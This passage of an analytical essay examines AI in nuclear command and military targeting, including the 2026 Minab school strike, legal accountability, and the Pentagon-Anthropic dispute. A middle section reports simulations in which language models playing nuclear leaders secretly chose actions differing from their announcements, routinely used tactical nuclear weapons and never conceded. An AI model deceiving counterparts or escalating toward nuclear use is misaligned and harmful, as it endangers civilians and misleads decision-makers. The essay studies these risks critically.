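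Most of these states had already endorsed the principle. RSIS reports that the three Western powers objected because the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks. These objections have some merit, since better software might well have recognised the sunlight in 1983. But as a result, each government still decides for itself whether it is keeping its promise.

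Governments had another chance to endorse human control over nuclear weapons in May 2026, at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of these weapons. The first draft of the final document referred to human control, but the fourth did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, though the UN summary did not name an objector. The wording on human control was already gone when the conference failed to agree on any document, largely because of a dispute over Iran.

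More than a dozen Nobel laureates went further on 16 July, when they signed a declaration in Rome after a three-day meeting at the Vatican (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). In *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), they called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. They did not define "reckless", and governments could argue about the word for years. More practically, they asked states to give leaders more time to decide and to stop planning to launch on warning. These changes would reduce the danger from a false alarm, whether it came from AI, an older computer or a person.

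In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. The distinction is clear enough for a weapon, but it is much less clear what keeping a human in the loop means for "informing" a president. An analyst who spends ten seconds reading an AI-written summary before passing it on might count. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no agreed definitions or guidelines, and that the major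 nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

A leader could have full control of nuclear weapons and still be badly misled by a warning system. In a made-up example, an enemy attacks on 100 out of 100,000 tense days. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other days, so it correctly reports 99 attacks and falsely reports 999. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is therefore about 9%. A president who hears that the system is 99% accurate could easily think the chance was 99%, and that misunderstanding could largely determine the president's decision.

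Officers with other evidence could correct the mistake, as Petrov did. That would be harder if the same AI had also combined the radar and intelligence reports, because sources that seemed separate would then share the same fault. Kimball quotes a 2025 warning from Shanahan, by then retired, that this sort of combined picture "may create false confidence". Automation bias would make the problem worse.

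Kimball therefore considers a human in the loop necessary but not enough. He wants states to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. He would also forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets, including during a war, when officers might ask software for a quick list of new options. The second rule would limit AI's influence over the leader, which a ban on autonomous launch would not do.

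### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Newer models have since replaced them. In each of the 329 turns, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident.

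Both sides threatened or signalled nuclear action in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never reached it, Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In his main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to simulated accidents that worsened an already extreme choice, but some of his footnotes describe them as deliberate choices.

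No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. This may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants AI to advise a leader. Both sides made concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and an adviser that never suggested any would have left out the option that worked.

GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a final turn, after which the loser had no future to protect, whereas a real president with ten minutes to decide would still care about what happened afterward. The result therefore doesn't show that AI panics when time is short. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the different stories in which they appeared.

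No humans played the same games, so the results can't show that people would have been more careful. But Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. No government is publicly known to let such models command nuclear forces, and a model playing a fictional ruler may behave differently from one asked for advice. The games are a good reason to test a model thoroughly before it advises anyone on escalation, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real war is.

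### Could anyone check a promise about software?

Nolan thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because it would be harder to monitor. He told the Guardian in July 2023 that Oppenheimer had needed $2 billion and thousands of people to build the bomb, and that it is relatively easy to notice a country working on that scale (Milmo 2023, *Nolan highlights 'parallels' between Oppenheimer and AI experts*).

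He was talking about the control of AI in general, but the point is even stronger for a promise about nuclear command. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a software rule that requires human approval. Inspectors who saw that rule could not be sure it would still be there the next day, and no government would willingly show its rivals the code, since they might learn how to attack it. Checking physical weapons has also become harder since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

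A promise to keep two systems physically unconnected would be easier to check than a promise that an algorithm is safe, although inspectors would still need access to highly secret sites. States could also tell each other how many people must approve a launch and practise that procedure in exercises that others can observe, but neither this nor inspections would prove that they were keeping their promises.

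But leaders also have a selfish reason to keep this promise, since few would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval. That reason weakens if they expect to be killed before they can respond, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

### Nolan's other fear

When Mecklin interviewed him for the Bulletin in May 2023, two months before the New York panel, Nolan thought nuclear war was far more likely to start with tactical weapons than with a false alarm. People could come to regard tactical nuclear weapons as acceptable, use a few, and then fight larger and larger wars. He also mentioned the possibility of bombers "getting the wrong signal", as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

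This is in tension with his warning about automation. A president could carefully consider the evidence, order a small nuclear strike, and still keep every promise in the table above. If Nolan was right in May, the greater danger would remain even if AI were kept out of the launch decision.

The two fears overlap where AI affects what leaders consider normal. Nolan told Mecklin that while researching the film he had started to see nuclear weapons as more ordinary, because he kept comparing their sizes and death tolls. Software that listed nuclear strikes beside conventional ones, each with its estimated casualties, might have the same effect on a military staff. Payne's models came close to what Nolan described. They used tactical nuclear weapons routinely and mostly stopped short of all-out war, but in a real war neither side could count on the other to stop there.

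People can make nuclear weapons seem ordinary without AI, however. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would give tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role. Officials had previewed the change at the same conference where Correll spoke about integrating AI.

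## Who answers when AI helps choose targets?

Within a week of *Oppenheimer*'s release in July 2023, Alex Karp drew nearly the opposite lesson from the physicist's life. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In a New York Times guest essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, he argued that democracies should build AI weapons and that American technology companies should help.

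Karp called concerns about AI "not unjustified", as Fortune (2023) quoted him, and accepted that nobody understands the latest language models well. He wanted limits on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids and defence networks. But he thought that if the United States paused, its rivals would keep going, and governments with fewer scruples would have the weapons anyway.

The rest of the argument is about deterrence. The great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, and many strategists think fear of nuclear retaliation is the main reason. To create that fear, the United States had to have the bomb; a good case against using it would not have been enough. If AI shapes this century's politics as nuclear arms shaped the last, a democracy without AI weapons could lose a war, or have to make concessions to avoid one. Nolan held inventors responsible for what they build,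 and Karp would also hold engineers who refuse military work responsible for that outcome.

Karp's company profits if governments agree with him, though that doesn't make him wrong. The history of the Manhattan Project is a better reason for caution. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Karp could fairly reply that nobody knew this in 1942, when officials had to decide whether to build a bomb based on a guess.

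Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used the same comparison to argue for restraint. In April 2024 he opened a Vienna conference on autonomous weapons that 144 states attended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* reports that he called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and warned that the time for preventive action was running out. His use of the comparison was closer to Oppenheimer's later campaign for international control than to the effort to build the bomb before an enemy could, which Karp had in mind.

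### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. After a month the figure was 13,000. Maven is a decision-support system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that it combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps staff choose weapons for them. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that Google left after thousands of its employees protested in 2018.

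A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Unlike the 36 seconds the invented officer had for each approval, that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, since many people worked at once and the military had kept files on some sites for years.

One of those files was wrong. On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International that Air Force Times cited.

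American staff had several chances to notice that the site had changed. In 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged changes there, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three people told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

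Bloomberg reported the most about Maven. Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven listed it among its recommended targets. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

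Most of this account comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting themselves or their colleagues. If it is right, the error was in the records before Maven processed them, and planners with paper files could have made the same mistake. But they would have taken longer, and somebody might have looked at a recent photograph in that time. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

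Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that deadly mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that only copies existing military tasks can make those mistakes happen faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Such a feature would not be hard to design. For example, the software could block a building from being recommended as a target until somebody had compared the building's file with a current image.

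The need to keep up with rivals, which is central to Karp's argument, does little to excuse the haste in Minab. The building couldn't move, and the United States and Israel chose the day of the attack. Commanders wanted to hit many sites at once, before the Iranians could react, but they could have verified the fixed ones in the weeks before.

### Who has blamed what?

Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", without saying who made them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had told Congress in May only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

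Unnamed sources were blunter. Those in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for working from outdated information. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the file. Bloomberg's sources also blamed people, but for something closer to automation bias.

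Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In a narrow sense that may be true, since a program that repeats a wrong label has not malfunctioned. That leaves open whether Palantir should have designed the program to flag a label that old.

Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time, and accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central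 Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

Nolan expected people to blame the machine, but in this case hardly anyone with power has done so. The technology companies instead defend themselves by saying that a human made the decision. That is probably true, but it directs blame towards whichever officer approved the target, the person Elish expected to end up in the moral crumple zone. Amodei's answer raises another problem, because a supplier that doesn't know how a customer used its model in the most notorious strike of the war can hardly check whether the customer is keeping to its terms.

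The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. Investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, three weeks after the vote. No published official inquiry has found that AI caused the strike or ruled that out.

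### What does the law say?

The laws of war place duties on people and states, not on software. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before they attack it. They can use a computer's recommendation as part of that check, but the duty to verify is still theirs.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission applied this rule to Minab. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission believed the Americans had aimed at the school building because of intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, which they had failed to verify properly. It did not conclude that they knew the building was a school. It called the failure "beyond mere negligence"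 because they went ahead despite knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting something civilian (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026).

That is a finding of recklessness, which matters for AI because it doesn't require anyone to have known which target was wrong. In the hypothetical case of the 100 targets, the commander couldn't escape a charge of recklessness by pointing out that the software chose the ten wrong ones.

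However, the mission is not a court, and its finding is about a country, whereas convicting an individual is harder. The International Criminal Court, to which neither the United States nor Iran belongs, normally requires intent and knowledge, though some other tribunals have accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians. Commanders can also be guilty if they did nothing when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes. But that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an officer who honestly trusted a bad file may not have. If many people each made a small, honest mistake, there may be no one to convict, which is the legal version of a responsibility gap.

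Even then, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes reparations for unlawful attacks whether or not anyone identifies a guilty officer. Making it pay is difficult because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it. The United States did not reply when the UN mission asked for information and meetings.

The manufacturer faces the least legal risk. The US Supreme Court decided in 1988 that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Employees who knowingly helped to commit a war crime could face charges, but a prosecutor would have to prove what they knew.

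For example, when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, the US Navy punished nobody on the ship. Relatives sued the American government and the companies that had made the ship's combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, but did not admit legal liability.

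Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) called for prosecutions a week after the Minab strike. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for accountability for both those who planned the strike and those who carried it out. Including the planners matters because most of the reported failures happened before anyone fired a missile.

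### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human doesn't have to approve every shot, though people often read the directive that way. A commander who activates a weapon with a good understanding of what it will do, where and for how long may be exercising enough judgment. The directive bans no category of weapon, but senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because it is a policy rather than a law, a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

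The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems. If an officer approved the school as a target and a guided missile flew to the coordinates, the strike probably complied with the directive.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI-first" strategy under which officials had to include a right to "any lawful use" in AI contracts. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which let the armed forces use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons for now, saying that today's AI models were not reliable enough for them and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk.

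The Pentagon's best argument was that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive, and that a commander shouldn't have to wonder in the middle of a war whether a supplier approves. Anthropic could answer that nobody understands a model's weaknesses better than its maker, and that any firm may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. "Any lawful use" also protects the public less than it seems to, since no American law specifically prohibits fully autonomous weapons.

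Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Claude was still in Maven when the bombing began, because the armed forces couldn't remove it overnight.

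Nolan asks inventors to accept responsibility before a product does harm, and Anthropic did roughly that. Its refusal had limited effect, however. The government has since disclosed in a court brief that it used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. The exception for autonomous weapons also did not apply to Minab, where by all accounts people made the decisions after the AI gave recommendations.

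### Would a treaty help?

The Vienna conference ended with a call for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems", as Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reports. More than 120 states support a binding treaty, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war. In October 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general asked governments to agree on a treaty by 2026.

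The Red Cross reasons that soldiers can obey the law only if they can roughly foresee what a weapon will hit. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, as well as those that target people. It would allow others with limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. Under these rules, an autonomous system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea could be legal, but one that hunts for fighters in a city would be banned.

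The United States, Russia, India and Israel are among the states that have argued that existing law is enough. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. These governments also worry that a treaty would define a fast-changing technology badly and ban systems that might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. They could be right about that, but the existing rules specify what an attack must achieve, not how much a commander must understand about a machine before using it, and governments could interpret that very differently.

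Diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement that all the others want. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 166 to 3 for additional talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The Geneva group had to finish in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, so governments would still have to turn even a complete draft into law.

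Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the Geneva talks, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, yet most of the world stopped using the weapons. The precedent is less encouraging now because several European countries that feel threatened by Russia decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. Karp would probably see their decision as support for his argument about deterrence.

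The proposed treaties cover only autonomous weapons, so they would probably not have applied to the strike on Minab even if every state had signed one. A rule for decision support would have to cover more ordinary matters, such as how old a target's file may be, who must recheck it and whether that person can stop the strike.
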